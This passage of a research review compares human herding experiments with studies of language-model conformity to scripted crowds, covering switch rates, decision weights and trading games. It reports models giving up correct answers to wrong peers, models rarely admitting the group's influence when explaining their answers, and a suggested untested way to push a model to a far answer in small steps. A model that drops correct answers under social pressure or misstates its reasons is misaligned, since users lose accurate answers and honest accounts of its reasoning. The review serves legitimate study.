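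| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 29,923 | 30,683 |
| Chance that one's own signal is wrong at which half of people give it up | 68% | 61% |
| The same threshold as odds | 2.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Better option chosen when others should be followed | 44% | 60% |

The bias is smaller after the correction but does not disappear. People chose the better option 92% of the time when that meant following their own signal and 60% when it meant following others. Some gap is natural because the evidence is often stronger in the first case, but simulated players with no bias showed a gap of only 8 points at either level of noise. There is also some support for Weizsäcker's higher threshold, since straight lines fitted to the original data still put it at about 66% when the analysis includes only situations with more than 100 observations, where luck matters less.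 A threshold between 1.6 to 1 and 2 to 1 is a fair reading of both analyses.

The mistakes cost people less than the original figures suggest. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculate that people earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own signal. Weizsäcker's 53% isn't directly comparable because it is a share of the full prize, which even the best choice often fails to win.

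The threshold can also be expressed as the weight people give their own signal relative to the crowd's evidence. Suppose signals are right two times in three, and a person gives up their own signal only when the combined odds, including that signal, are 2 to 1 against it. The crowd's evidence must then reach 4 to 1, which means the person counts their own signal twice as heavily as the crowd's evidence. At the corrected threshold, they count it about 1.6 times as heavily. The experiments measure only this ratio, so they can't show whether people overrate their own signal or underrate everyone else's.

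In *The Wisdom Of Others*, Hanson suggests that people may rely on their own evidence to impress observers, because copying makes them look unsure of their information and judgment. This motive could matter in an office or a seminar, but it is less likely to explain behavior in sessions such as those of Goeree and colleagues, where people interacted only through computers and had money at stake on every guess.

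### Counting copied choices as fresh evidence

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, describe the opposite mistake. Their naive agents learn from other people but assume that everyone they observe acted only on a private signal. As a result, they count early signals again each time somebody else takes those signals into account.

Suppose five people in turn report their odds between answers A and B instead of simply guessing. Each draws a signal that is right two times in three. The first two draw A and the next three draw B. A rational person needs to combine only the latest report with their own signal. The reports then run 2 to 1 for A, 4 to 1, 2 to 1, even, and finally 2 to 1 for B, which is correct for two A signals and three B signals. A naive person treats all the earlier reports as independent and multiplies them together with their own signal.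 The third person then reports 4 to 1 for A despite holding a B signal, the fourth reports 16 to 1, and the fifth reports 256 to 1, even though the five signals together favor B.

A rational person should sometimes move away from a choice they see. Suppose one person reports odds of 2 to 1 for A, and two others who have seen this report, but not each other's, both report 4 to 1. A fourth person who sees all three reports should multiply the two later ones, giving 16 to 1, and then divide by the first, because both later reports already include it. The result is 8 to 1, the combined strength of the three people's signals. If the two later reports stay the same, a stronger first report should therefore lower the fourth person's estimate.

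Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker ran a game in which each person received a private number and estimated the sum of all the numbers drawn so far. When people answered one at a time, the right method was to add their own number to the latest estimate. About three quarters did so, and the others' mistakes did only mild damage. When four people answered at once, the right method often required subtracting some of the earlier estimates. Participants did this in only 16% of the cases where they should have, and the results were much worse. People can handle copied information when the arithmetic is easy, but few correct for it when it is complicated to track who saw whose estimates.

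The standard urn game can hardly detect this mistake. After two guesses of A, a rational person and a naive one will both choose A whatever ball they draw. The naive person is more confident, but their choice of urn doesn't show it. This helps explain why experiments with equally good signals mostly find people following others too little.

### Better-informed people and professionals

The difference shows when someone's own signal is strong enough that they should leave the herd. In 1998, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer tested whether better-informed participants could break a cascade. By Bayes' rule, they should be able to if their own evidence is stronger than the cascade's, which was 4 to 1 in the worked example.

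In *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?*, March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer (2012) had some participants watch other players guess in turn and then make their own guess, with a signal that was weaker than, equal to or stronger than those players' signals. Across almost 20,000 decisions, March and colleagues report almost no bias towards one's own signal. Participants sometimes trusted their own signal too much, but they lost much more by staying with a herd they should have left. They acted as though each choice they saw revealed a good deal about that player's own signal, as Eyster and Rabin's theory predicts.

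Alevy, Haigh and List (2007) ran a cascade experiment with traders from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and compared them with students. The traders were better at judging how informative earlier choices were, and they behaved the same whether the game involved gains or losses. But they still sometimes herded, and Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the experiment as a case of investors following the incorrect actions of others instead of their own signals.

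### How one person can make both mistakes

A person can make both mistakes at once. They can give each choice too little weight and still give the crowd too much, because they don't notice that most of its choices are copies.

Suppose someone counts each earlier choice as 0.4 of a signal, because other people are careless, but gives every choice the same weight however long the line is. Signals are right two times in three, and everyone so far has chosen A. If they were rational, their combined choices give odds of 4 to 1 in favor of A from the second choice on.

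| Earlier choices of A | Odds of A this person sees in them | Choice with one B signal (2 to 1 for B) | Choice with three B signals (8 to 1 for B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 | B, but should choose A | B, correctly |
| 6 | 5.3 to 1 | A, correctly | B, correctly |
| 10 | 16 to 1 | A, correctly | A, but should choose B |

This person relies too much on their own signal after seeing two choices and follows the crowd too readily after seeing ten. The pattern fits Weizsäcker's finding that people near the front of a line mostly follow their own signals, while later people learn from unanimous choices. In real experiments, though, a longer line does carry somewhat more evidence, so the pattern doesn't prove double counting. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues argue that people do better in such cases simply because the public signal is more valuable. In the experiment by March and colleagues, better-informed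 participants followed herds when it cost them money, which is stronger evidence of double counting.

The short chains of reasoning that Kübler and Weizsäcker describe could produce both mistakes at once. People who doubt that their predecessors interpreted their private signals sensibly will discount each guess. If they also overlook that those predecessors were learning from one another, they will count the same signal many times.

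### A human benchmark

A language model's behaviour in a cascade task can be compared with both Bayes' rule and human behaviour. Bayes' rule requires the model to drop its own signal when the odds against that signal exceed 1 to 1, while the average person does so at between 1.6 and 2 to 1. A model that switches at 1.3 to 1 conforms more than the average person but less than Bayes' rule requires. Experiments also need to vary the number of earlier choices, because a model could conform as much as people do after two choices but far more after twenty.

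Asch's subjects often followed the group on lines they could judge easily alone, while people in the urn experiments cling to a signal they know is wrong one time in three. The two results aren't directly comparable, because nobody told Asch's subjects how accurate the others were. Without knowing what each subject assumed, we can't calculate how much weight the group should have had, so we have no benchmark for converting the error rate into a decision weight. Asch's subjects also had to disagree out loud in front of the group, and they earned nothing for being right.

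Most prompts with a scripted crowd list other participants' answers without saying how accurate those participants are, so they resemble Asch's experiments more than urn experiments, in which people draw balls and guess in turn. If a model gives up 70% of its correct answers to such a crowd while people in urn experiments follow others too rarely, the contrast may come entirely from the task. For a fair comparison, researchers would give the model the same balls, stated accuracy and earlier guesses that people had, and measure how strong the odds against its own draw must be before it follows the others.

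## The case that models give in to crowds too easily

On one view, language models too readily abandon their own good evidence in favor of others' unsupported claims. Hussain and Nielbo warn that this could let one mistaken agent mislead a whole group and make it less reliable than any of its members.

Experiments leave little doubt that models give up correct answers when a scripted crowd contradicts them, in some cases on most of the questions. It is harder to show that they do so more often than the evidence warrants.

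### The first tests

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first Asch-style tests on four small models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B. Each model answered last in a written dialogue, after up to nine other participants had given the same wrong answer. All four conformed to some degree. To check that the dialogue format was not the cause, the researchers also tested Llama-3 with participants who gave assorted answers instead of agreeing on one. Adding more of these participants barely lowered its accuracy. Models had been less confident at the outset on questions where they gave in at least once than on questions where they never did. Llama-3 also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 across the 57 subjects in MMLU.

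Weng and colleagues followed in January 2025 with BenchForm, a set of reasoning and language puzzles that a model answers under five protocols. Under Raw, it answers alone. In the other four, six other participants answer first. They are all right under Correct Guidance and all wrong under Wrong Guidance. Under Trust they are right for several rounds and then wrong, and under Doubt they are wrong for several rounds and then right. Of the questions they had answered correctly alone, five models, each the largest in its series, got an average of 23.5% wrong under Wrong Guidance, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt. Llama3-70B's rate under Doubt fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six to three, but Qwen2-72B's rate rose from about 30% to 39.9% when one of the six disagreed with the rest.

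Weng and colleagues call all of these conformity rates, but the highest one, under Doubt, measures how often a model moves away from a group whose final answer is correct. So Llama3-70B's large drop reflects how it treats participants with a bad record. The Trust result is also weak evidence of excessive conformity, since it is reasonable to defer somewhat to people who have been right several times in a row, which leaves Wrong Guidance as the clearest test of the three.

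Models do not reliably report the group's influence on their answers. Weng and colleagues asked two models to explain answers on which they had conformed. Llama3-70B mentioned the influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260.

### One wrong peer, then four

Hussain and Nielbo collected more than a million graded answers from 23 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Their test has three steps:

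1. Each model answers every question alone. There are 14,042 questions from MMLU, 427 from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and 4,326 from SimpleQA.
2. The researchers take the questions that the model got right and ask them again in a fresh prompt. It now quotes other AI assistants who name a wrong answer, in short sentences such as "I believe it is A."
3. The model has to answer at once, without reasoning first. The researchers count how often it switches to the assistants' answer.

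The table gives the share of correct answers that switched, averaged over the 23 models.

| What the model sees | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong peers and one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who say they are certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who give a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

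When one unidentified assistant backed a wrong option, the models changed one in nine of their correct MMLU answers, and when four did, the models changed twice as many. Models also change some answers whenever the prompt changes, and Hussain and Nielbo ran no control with neutral text to measure this. If the changes had been random, though, about a third of the new MMLU answers would have matched the peers' option, but 84% did.

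Hu and Qu (2026) ran such a control on six small models in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. The models changed 10.3% of their correct answers when told only to double-check, but 66.5% when the prompt repeated "The answer is X" six times without attributing it to anyone. Much of what looks like following a crowd may therefore be a response to repeated text. This weakens the comparison with Asch's experiment, but it doesn't make the models' behavior more reasonable, because unattributed text is weaker evidence than the agreement of several people.

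Soffer and colleagues found lower rates when they showed 12 open-weight models seven unanimous wrong answers. The models switched on 13.3% of the questions they had solved alone, and on 6.7% when they could reason first. Both figures are well below the rate of about one in three among Asch's subjects. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, switched on 40.8%, but none of the others switched on more than 16.9%. Labeling the peers as members of the model's own group or of another group changed the average by a few percentage points.

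### Dissenters, certainty and reasons

When one of the four peers in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment gives the right answer, the rate at which models switch to the wrong answer falls by about a third on MMLU, a sixth on GPQA and a quarter on SimpleQA. Asch's subjects benefited much more from a truthful partner. A dissenter who names a different wrong answer barely helps, so the content of the dissent seems to matter more than the broken unanimity.

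A correct dissenter doesn't help every model. In Soffer and colleagues' test, replacing one of the seven wrong peers with a correct one left the average switch rate almost unchanged, at 14.1%. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters switched slightly less often, but five of the eight smaller ones switched more often. Hussain and Nielbo's models all have at least 14 billion parameters, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

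Models switched less often on all three question sets when all four peers said that they were "absolutely certain", and the rate fell in at least 21 of the 23 models on each set. A short reason from the peers raised the switching rate on MMLU by 2.1 points, though it rose in only 14 models. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models treat a reason as evidence and claims of certainty as grounds for suspicion. That would be sensible, because anyone can claim to be certain, while someone who gives a reason has usually thought about the question.

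But the peers in this experiment gave an empty reason, that their answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", which would fit almost any question. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares empty and specific reasons directly, using a single peer who gives a wrong answer. Models adopted the answer 64.4% of the time when the peer just stated it, 78.2% when the peer added an uninformative reason, and 87.0% when the peer gave a wrong argument about the question itself. The rise of almost 14 points from adding an uninformative reason is some of the better evidence that models give in too easily, because such a reason gives them nothing to check, which suggests that they respond partly to the form of an argument.

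The finding about certainty may not generalise. Zhu and colleagues found that confident phrases such as "Kings, of course" made all four of their models conform more than neutral phrases did. Hussain and Nielbo tested only one wording, and most of their models were newer and larger. Either difference could explain why the results conflict.

### Which models and which answers

Individual models varied widely around Hussain and Nielbo's averages. Faced with four wrong peers on MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat abandoned 1.8% of its correct answers and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat abandoned 83.7%. More accurate models switched less often. The correlation between accuracy and switching was −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA. Switching on MMLU had almost no correlation (0.01) with the number of parameters a model uses at each step. Microsoft's phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, abandoned 6.0% of its correct answers,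 while the Swiss model Apertus, with 70 billion, abandoned 19.5%.

Weng and colleagues concluded that larger models are more independent. Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters kept 19.6% of its correct answers under both Trust and Doubt, while the version with 72 billion kept 57.6%. Soffer and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. In their test, larger models solved far more questions alone, and models conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for them, so larger models may conform less only because the questions are easier for them. Size itself predicted conformity when models could reason before answering. It did not significantly predict conformity when they answered at once, although twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

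The link between accuracy and switching is strongest across subjects. Hussain and Nielbo averaged the 23 models' results for each of the 57 MMLU subjects and found a correlation of −0.92. This figure is not directly comparable with the −0.64 across models, because averaging removes much of the noise that separates individual models. It does agree with what Zhu and colleagues had found for Llama-3 alone.

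Models also gave up some kinds of fact more readily than others. On SimpleQA, they abandoned 77.5% of their correct answers when the answer was a number, 74.4% when it was a date, and 59.8% when it was a person's name. Hussain and Nielbo's explanation is that models give way most when they cannot check an answer. Even Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, the steadiest model on both multiple-choice sets, gave up 63.0% of its correct SimpleQA answers.

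It is rational to rely more on others when one's own evidence is weak, so showing that models conform too much requires evidence that they defer more than their uncertainty justifies.

### Were the lost answers lucky guesses?

A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and it loses nothing by replacing a guess with the group's answer. Suppose that models either know an answer or guess at random. Their average accuracy on GPQA was 36.9%, so they would know about 16% of the answers and guess another 21% correctly. Guesses would then make up 57% of their correct answers. On MMLU, where they were much more accurate, the share would be about 12%.

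Hussain and Nielbo respond by singling out correct answers that a model also kept against one wrong peer, since a model should give up a guess more easily. When four peers disagreed, models switched on 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. For the other correct answers, the rates were 73.4% and 84.0%.

This answers the objection better on MMLU than on GPQA. Four peers reversed 22.8% of all correct MMLU answers, nearly twice the estimated share of guesses, so guessing can't explain all the reversals. On GPQA, one peer reversed 36.5 of every 100 correct answers. Even if all of those were guesses, about 20 of the original 57 guesses would remain among the 63 or so answers that survived. Guesses would then make up nearly a third of the surviving answers, and models switched on about a third of the surviving answers, so guessing could account for most of those switches.

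Models rarely guess the right answer by luck on SimpleQA, where they have to produce a name or a date without seeing any options. The high rate there can still be defended, because these models answered only 9.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly and so had good reason to doubt themselves. Independent agreement is also stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers.

Even when a model knows the answer, whether it should follow its peers depends on how independent they are. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one option out of four and considers the other three equally likely. Its own answer is then 27 times as likely as the one its peers name. If each peer is right half the time and picks evenly among the wrong options otherwise, one peer's answer multiplies the odds of that option against the model's own by 3. Four independent peers multiply them by 81, so the model should switch.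 If all four repeat a single source, they multiply the odds by only 3, and the model should keep its answer.

Hussain and Nielbo tell the model only that four other AI assistants answered the question. Whether 22.8% is too high therefore depends largely on how independent the model should assume those assistants are. It has good reason to assume they are not independent, because language models often learn from similar data and can make the same errors.

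### What a model retains after giving in

A model that repeats the group's answer may still have the information that contradicts it. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for this information inside four open-weight models, using two-step questions. One asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. To answer Madrid, a model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. The model first answers alone, then answers again after three scripted peers say Rome. The four models gave in on 8% to 90% of questions.

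Ni and Zou examined each model as it began its second answer, using a tool that translates its internal activity into the words it is close to producing. They checked how often the missing step, such as Spain, ranked among the top 100 candidates, and how often an unrelated entity of the same kind did. When the model gave in, the missing step ranked there more often than the unrelated entity, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B and by 22 and 24 points in two other models. The difference was only 3 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but it rose to 25 when the prompt hid the model's first answer.

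These results support the charge that models give in even when they have what they need to answer correctly. They don't show that the models still believed their first answer, and Ni and Zou are careful not to claim that. Models that gave in also carried traces of the step behind the group's answer (Italy, for example), and an agent that had weighed both possibilities and sided with the group might look much the same.

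Hiding the first answer also changed how often models gave in, raising Qwen3.5-4B's rate from 8% to 89%. Hussain and Nielbo do not show models their earlier answers either, so their rates may overstate how often a model abandons a position it has already taken in a conversation. Soffer and colleagues also hide the earlier answer but still find low rates, so the effect probably varies between models and tasks.

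### When several answers fit

All of these tests used models weaker than the leading commercial ones. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, covers six frontier models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked a few questions many times, whereas most researchers ask many questions once each. A model can answer the same prompt differently on each attempt, and the spread of its answers shows how strongly it leans towards each one.

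The researchers used ten sentences with a missing word. In one, Anna has studied for weeks but still feels ___ when she sees trigonometry problems. Each model first filled the blank freely 100 times. Another model then suggested words that the first had never written, which were near, moderately far or far in meaning from its favourite word. The first model then answered multiple-choice questions that each offered two of these words and two fillers. It answered each question 100 times alone, and 100 times after seeing 1, 2, 5 or 10 participants all choose the word it had picked less often.

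The favourite word of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for Anna's feeling was "dread". The table shows how often it chose another word instead.

| Word the participants chose | Alone | 1 participant | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anxiety (near) | 0% | 22% | 66% | 96% | 68% |
| unease (medium) | 0% | 2% | 28% | 36% | 43% |
| excitement (far) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all models and sentences, ten participants raised the share of near words by 30 percentage points and of medium words by 24, but had no effect on far words. The largest shift, 49 points, was towards words the model had sometimes written itself when filling the blank freely. This shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a few cases, participants made a model less likely to choose their word. One model chose "deserted" for an almost empty gallery 43% of the time on its own, but only 2%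 of the time after five participants had chosen it.

Average conformity hardly changed between five and ten participants, and sometimes it fell, as it did for "anxiety". Rajasekaran and Vasileiou note that this goes against the intuition that a bigger group should have more influence. But it is consistent with Bayes' rule if the participants may have copied one another. Suppose there are two possible answers, each participant is right 80% of the time, and there is a one-in-ten chance that they all repeat one person. Five identical answers then favour that answer by about 18 to 1, but ten favour it by only about 9 to 1, because ten independent people would rarely all agree, so their agreement suggests copying.

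It is hard to call these shifts errors, because both "dread" and "anxiety" fit the sentence. The prompt asks for the most appropriate response, and other people's choices are reasonable evidence about which word readers would find most natural. GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" over "dread" when alone, which suggests a firm preference, but that is not strong evidence that "anxiety" is wrong. The shift would matter more in an exam that accepted only one of the words. It would also matter if someone wanted the model's own judgment, for example on whether a sentence reads well, because the model would be repeating the opinion it had just read.

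The far words are the closest match to Asch's lines, because the model has a plainly better answer available. The frontier models conformed less on these words than people did on the lines. Asch's subjects answered wrongly on more than a third of trials, whereas none of the six models shifted by more than 2 points towards a far word, even with ten participants against it. This counts against the broadest version of the view, that a large enough crowd can make a model say anything. It doesn't show how often frontier models would give up a correct date or name, where the open-weight models did worst.

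Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also suggest that someone could overcome the models' resistance to far words by leading a model to a far word in small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents. They did not test this.

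## The case that models rely too much on their own signal

When an experiment states how accurate the evidence is, models often follow others less than people do. Some stick with their own signal even when the others' choices clearly outweigh it. People usually make the same mistake in cascade experiments, but to a lesser degree. If models generally behave this way, a group of them would waste much of what its members know, because each would ignore the evidence in the others' choices.

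### A market with a 70% signal

The main evidence comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), in which two Federal Reserve economists had language models play a trading game. Cipriani and Guarino had earlier run the game with 32 professionals from financial institutions in London for *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2009).

The game has one asset, which is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability. Each of eight traders can receive a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A white signal suggests that the asset is worth 100, and a blue signal suggests 0. A computer picks the traders one at a time, and everyone sees whether each one buys, sells or does nothing. A buyer earns the asset's value minus the price, and a seller earns the price minus the value.

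Before each trade, everyone states what they would do with a white signal and what they would do with a blue one. The pair of answers shows directly whether the signal affects their choice:

- Traders who buy on white and sell on blue follow their signal. Hansen and Lee call this "rational".
- Traders who act on one signal but stay out of the market on the other follow it partly.
- Traders who buy on both signals, or sell on both, are trading in a cascade. They are herding if they go along with most of the earlier trades, and are contrarian if they go against them.
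- Some traders stay out whatever their signal, and a few make the plain error of selling on white and buying on blue.

In the first treatment, a computerised dealer sets the price at the asset's expected value given the trades so far. The price starts at 50, rises to 70 after one purchase and reaches 84 after two. Under this pricing rule, traders do best to follow their own signals, as Avery and Zemsky's theory predicts.

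In the second treatment, the dealer's formula assumes an 85% chance that nothing has happened to the asset and that everyone is trading at random, so purchases raise the price slowly, to 54, 58 and then 62. A trader with a signal knows that something has happened, and that each earlier trade had a 95% chance of coming from an informed trader. After two purchases, a trader with a blue signal should value the asset at about 69. The price is only 58, so the trader should ignore the signal and buy.

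### What the models did

Hansen and Lee tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B, and Amazon's Nova Pro. The table shows the professionals' results beside the four-model average from the revised draft, Hansen and Lee (2026).

| Decision | Professionals, first treatment | Models, first treatment | Professionals, second treatment | Models, second treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
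| Followed the signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Followed it partly | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Traded in a cascade | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Stayed out whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Made an error | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

All of the models' cascade trades went against the market. In the second treatment, herding would have been profitable in 37% of their decisions, but they never herded. The professionals also missed most of their chances to herd profitably. Hansen and Lee estimate that they did so in about 4% of decisions, when they could have in about 40%. The estimate is rough because it comes from a simulation. The simulation also produces some contrarian trading in the second treatment, whereas Cipriani and Guarino (2008) report none in the working-paper version of their study.

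Models varied widely around these averages. In the first treatment, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 71%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so in only 37% and 38%, less often than the professionals.

The result may not hold for current models, because all four models are now old and the March 2026 draft and the slides Hansen and Lee presented that June still use them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey from November, contrasts this result with a simulated market in which similar prompts made models trade alike, and notes that nobody has tested which pattern dominates in live markets.

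### Why the models ignored other traders

A trader can produce most of these results with one shortcut, which is to look only at the signal. Such a trader values the asset at 70 after white and 30 after blue, and so buys on white and sells on blue while the price is between those values. Once two purchases have pushed the price to 84, the trader sells on either signal, which is a contrarian trade. At exactly 70, buying on white offers no profit, so the trader may stay out and follow the signal only partly. In the second treatment, the price passes 70 only once purchases outnumber sales by six, so the shortcut almost always produces a decision that counts as rational.

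The models' own explanations fit this account, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. In 63% of the explanations, the model calculated the asset's value from its signal alone. For example, one model with a blue signal was willing to buy at 15.52 because it calculated that the asset was worth 30. But the dealer had based that price on the earlier trades, which together with a blue signal imply a value of about 7. Llama 3 rarely did this calculation and mentioned market trends more often, yet it still followed its signal almost every time.

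The high share of "rational" decisions is therefore poor evidence that the models weighed their information well. In the second treatment, a model that always followed its own signal had a decision weight close to zero on the public signal, and it was wrong whenever herding would have been the better choice.

The instructions never gave the 95% figure, so the models could not have calculated exactly how much the earlier trades revealed. But a third treatment kept the price at 50 and removed any doubt that the traders were informed. The models still followed their own signals more than 99% of the time, although herding would have been profitable in 38% of decisions.

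Relying heavily on their own signal may be good for the market as a whole. In Hansen and Lee's simulations, the price settles on the asset's true value when everyone follows their own signal, but some herds get stuck on the wrong value when everyone maximises their own expected profit. Banerjee described this kind of loss to others.

Traders who ignore one another can still move together if they all have the same information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who acted at random. The price tracked the asset's fair value more closely as the models' share grew, because they all detected when the price was too high or too low. If their shared information were wrong, they could all push the price the wrong way without copying anyone.

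### Instructions to herd and misleading colours

Hansen and Lee also tried adding a line to the prompt that advised herding whenever they calculated that it was optimal. With this line, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second treatment, although the calculation favoured herding in 82%. Nova Pro never herded. Most of the models could therefore follow advice to herd, but the test doesn't show that they could recognise when herding was optimal, because the prompt contained the answer.

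The average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. This gain is probably overstated, because the formula for the asset's value treats every purchase as evidence of a white signal, even when the prompt told the buyer to buy regardless of the signal. The formula therefore counts copied choices as new evidence, the mistake that Eyster and Rabin describe in people.

Another variation changed the colours of the signals. Using green for good news and red for bad news made little difference, but reversing them cut the share of decisions that followed the signal in the second treatment from 99% to 51%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, even though the prompt explained what the colours meant. Llama 3 sometimes bought regardless of its signal, and some of those decisions were herding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave similar results under either colour scheme. At least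 in the older models, then, reliance on the private signal depended partly on the signal's name and not just on its accuracy.

### Nine models and three accuracies

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measured decision weights directly in nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played a doctor, a lawyer or an investment analyst choosing between two equally likely answers. It received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, some human and some AI. The prompt stated how accurate the clue and the advisers were. The model then gave its choice and rated its confidence on a scale from 50 to 100. Each model completed 52 cases per scenario three times.

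The researchers converted the stated confidence into log-odds and used a regression to estimate separate decision weights for the private clue, the human advisers and the AI advisers. The correct weight is again 1. The models gave human and AI advisers almost identical weights, so the table combines them. Its last two columns convert each weight into the confidence that a single clue or adviser would produce.

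| Scenario | Stated accuracy | Weight on own clue | Weight on advisers | Confidence from own clue | Confidence from one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 54% | 58% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 60% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 67% | 65% |

Only the investment scenario supports the view that models rely too much on their own signal. Even there, the models counted their own signal about 1.2 times as heavily as an adviser's decision, while people in urn experiments count theirs 1.6 to 2 times as heavily as the crowd's evidence. The paper's conclusion is that models are cautious when evidence is fairly reliable, but lean too heavily on the crowd when the evidence is very uncertain.

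That conclusion goes further than the data allow, because each accuracy appeared in only one scenario. The legal cases differed from the others in subject and wording as well as accuracy. A model might have its own view of how much "circumstantial evidence" should count, whatever figure the prompt gives. The medical and investment scenarios suggest that the setting matters. Their accuracies are only about three points apart, yet the models gave the advisers slightly more weight than their own clue in one and less in the other. To separate the effect of accuracy from that of setting, researchers would have to test every accuracy in every scenario.

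The weights also exaggerate small differences in confidence near 50%. A model that gives 60% when the correct figure is 55% has doubled the log-odds, so its weight is 2. If it gives 75% when the correct figure is 70%, its weight is only 1.3. The legal weight of 1.55 corresponds to an overstatement of less than three points, which a model could produce by rounding. But rounding alone doesn't explain why the models gave the advisers almost twice the weight of the private clue. When the legal evidence was evenly balanced, the models followed their own clue only 40% of the time, compared with 54% in the medical scenario and 61% in the investment scenario.

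A model's stated confidence may be a poor measure of whether it is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, finds that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer. The probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers are a better guide to correctness.

The models' choices avoid this problem, and they don't suggest that models follow others less than people do. When the evidence favoured one answer by the strength of a single signal, the models chose it 94% of the time in the medical scenario and 85% in the investment scenario. If a third of these cases set two advisers against the model's own clue, and every wrong choice came from those cases, the models would have followed the advisers 82% of the time in the medical scenario and 56% in the investment one. People in cascade experiments followed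 others in about 60% of the cases where they should have, by the corrected estimate.

### Clinging to an answer and then dropping it

In both of these experiments, the prompt supplies the private signal. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, instead tested a signal that comes from the model's own knowledge. They asked the model for the latitude of a city and offered two possible answers. After it chose, they gave it the answer of a fictitious adviser, described as another language model with an accuracy from 50% to 100%. In half of the conditions, the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the prompt replaced that answer with "xx".

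The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it was shown that answer and 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Showing the model its earlier answer gave it no new information about the city, but raised its confidence by about 21 points even when the adviser's answer was hidden.

The researchers checked whether the model was just copying what it saw. They asked it which of two numbers was even, and in some trials replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time but its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so its answers still depended on the question. Newer models also favor their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that six recent open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in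 their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

Gemma relied too little on its own signal when it could not see its first answer. Under Bayes' rule, a model choosing between two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its first answer. Kumaran and colleagues estimated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to each answer, adjusted to match how often it was right, and found the confidence level at which it switched half the time.

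| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which the model should switch | Confidence at which it switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, yet Gemma often gave up answers that it had a 77% chance of getting right. Some of this was noise, because Gemma also changed some hidden answers when it received no advice. Gemma was also told in the prompt that the adviser had trained on the same data, which is a reason to give its disagreement even less weight.

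On average, contrary advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. These ratios compare changes in probability, so they aren't decision weights on the log-odds scale. When the model could see its first answer, its bias toward that answer and its overreaction to contrary advice partly cancelled out. After contrary advice, its confidence in the first answer was on average 9 points too high if it could see that answer and 30 points too low if it couldn't.

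A model can therefore rely too much or too little on its own knowledge depending on whether its earlier answer is still in the prompt. This could have affected Hansen and Lee's results, because they included each model's earlier decisions and stated reasons in its prompt. If a model valued the asset at 70 in one round, that calculation would stay in its prompt in later rounds.

### Analysts' opinions in long reports

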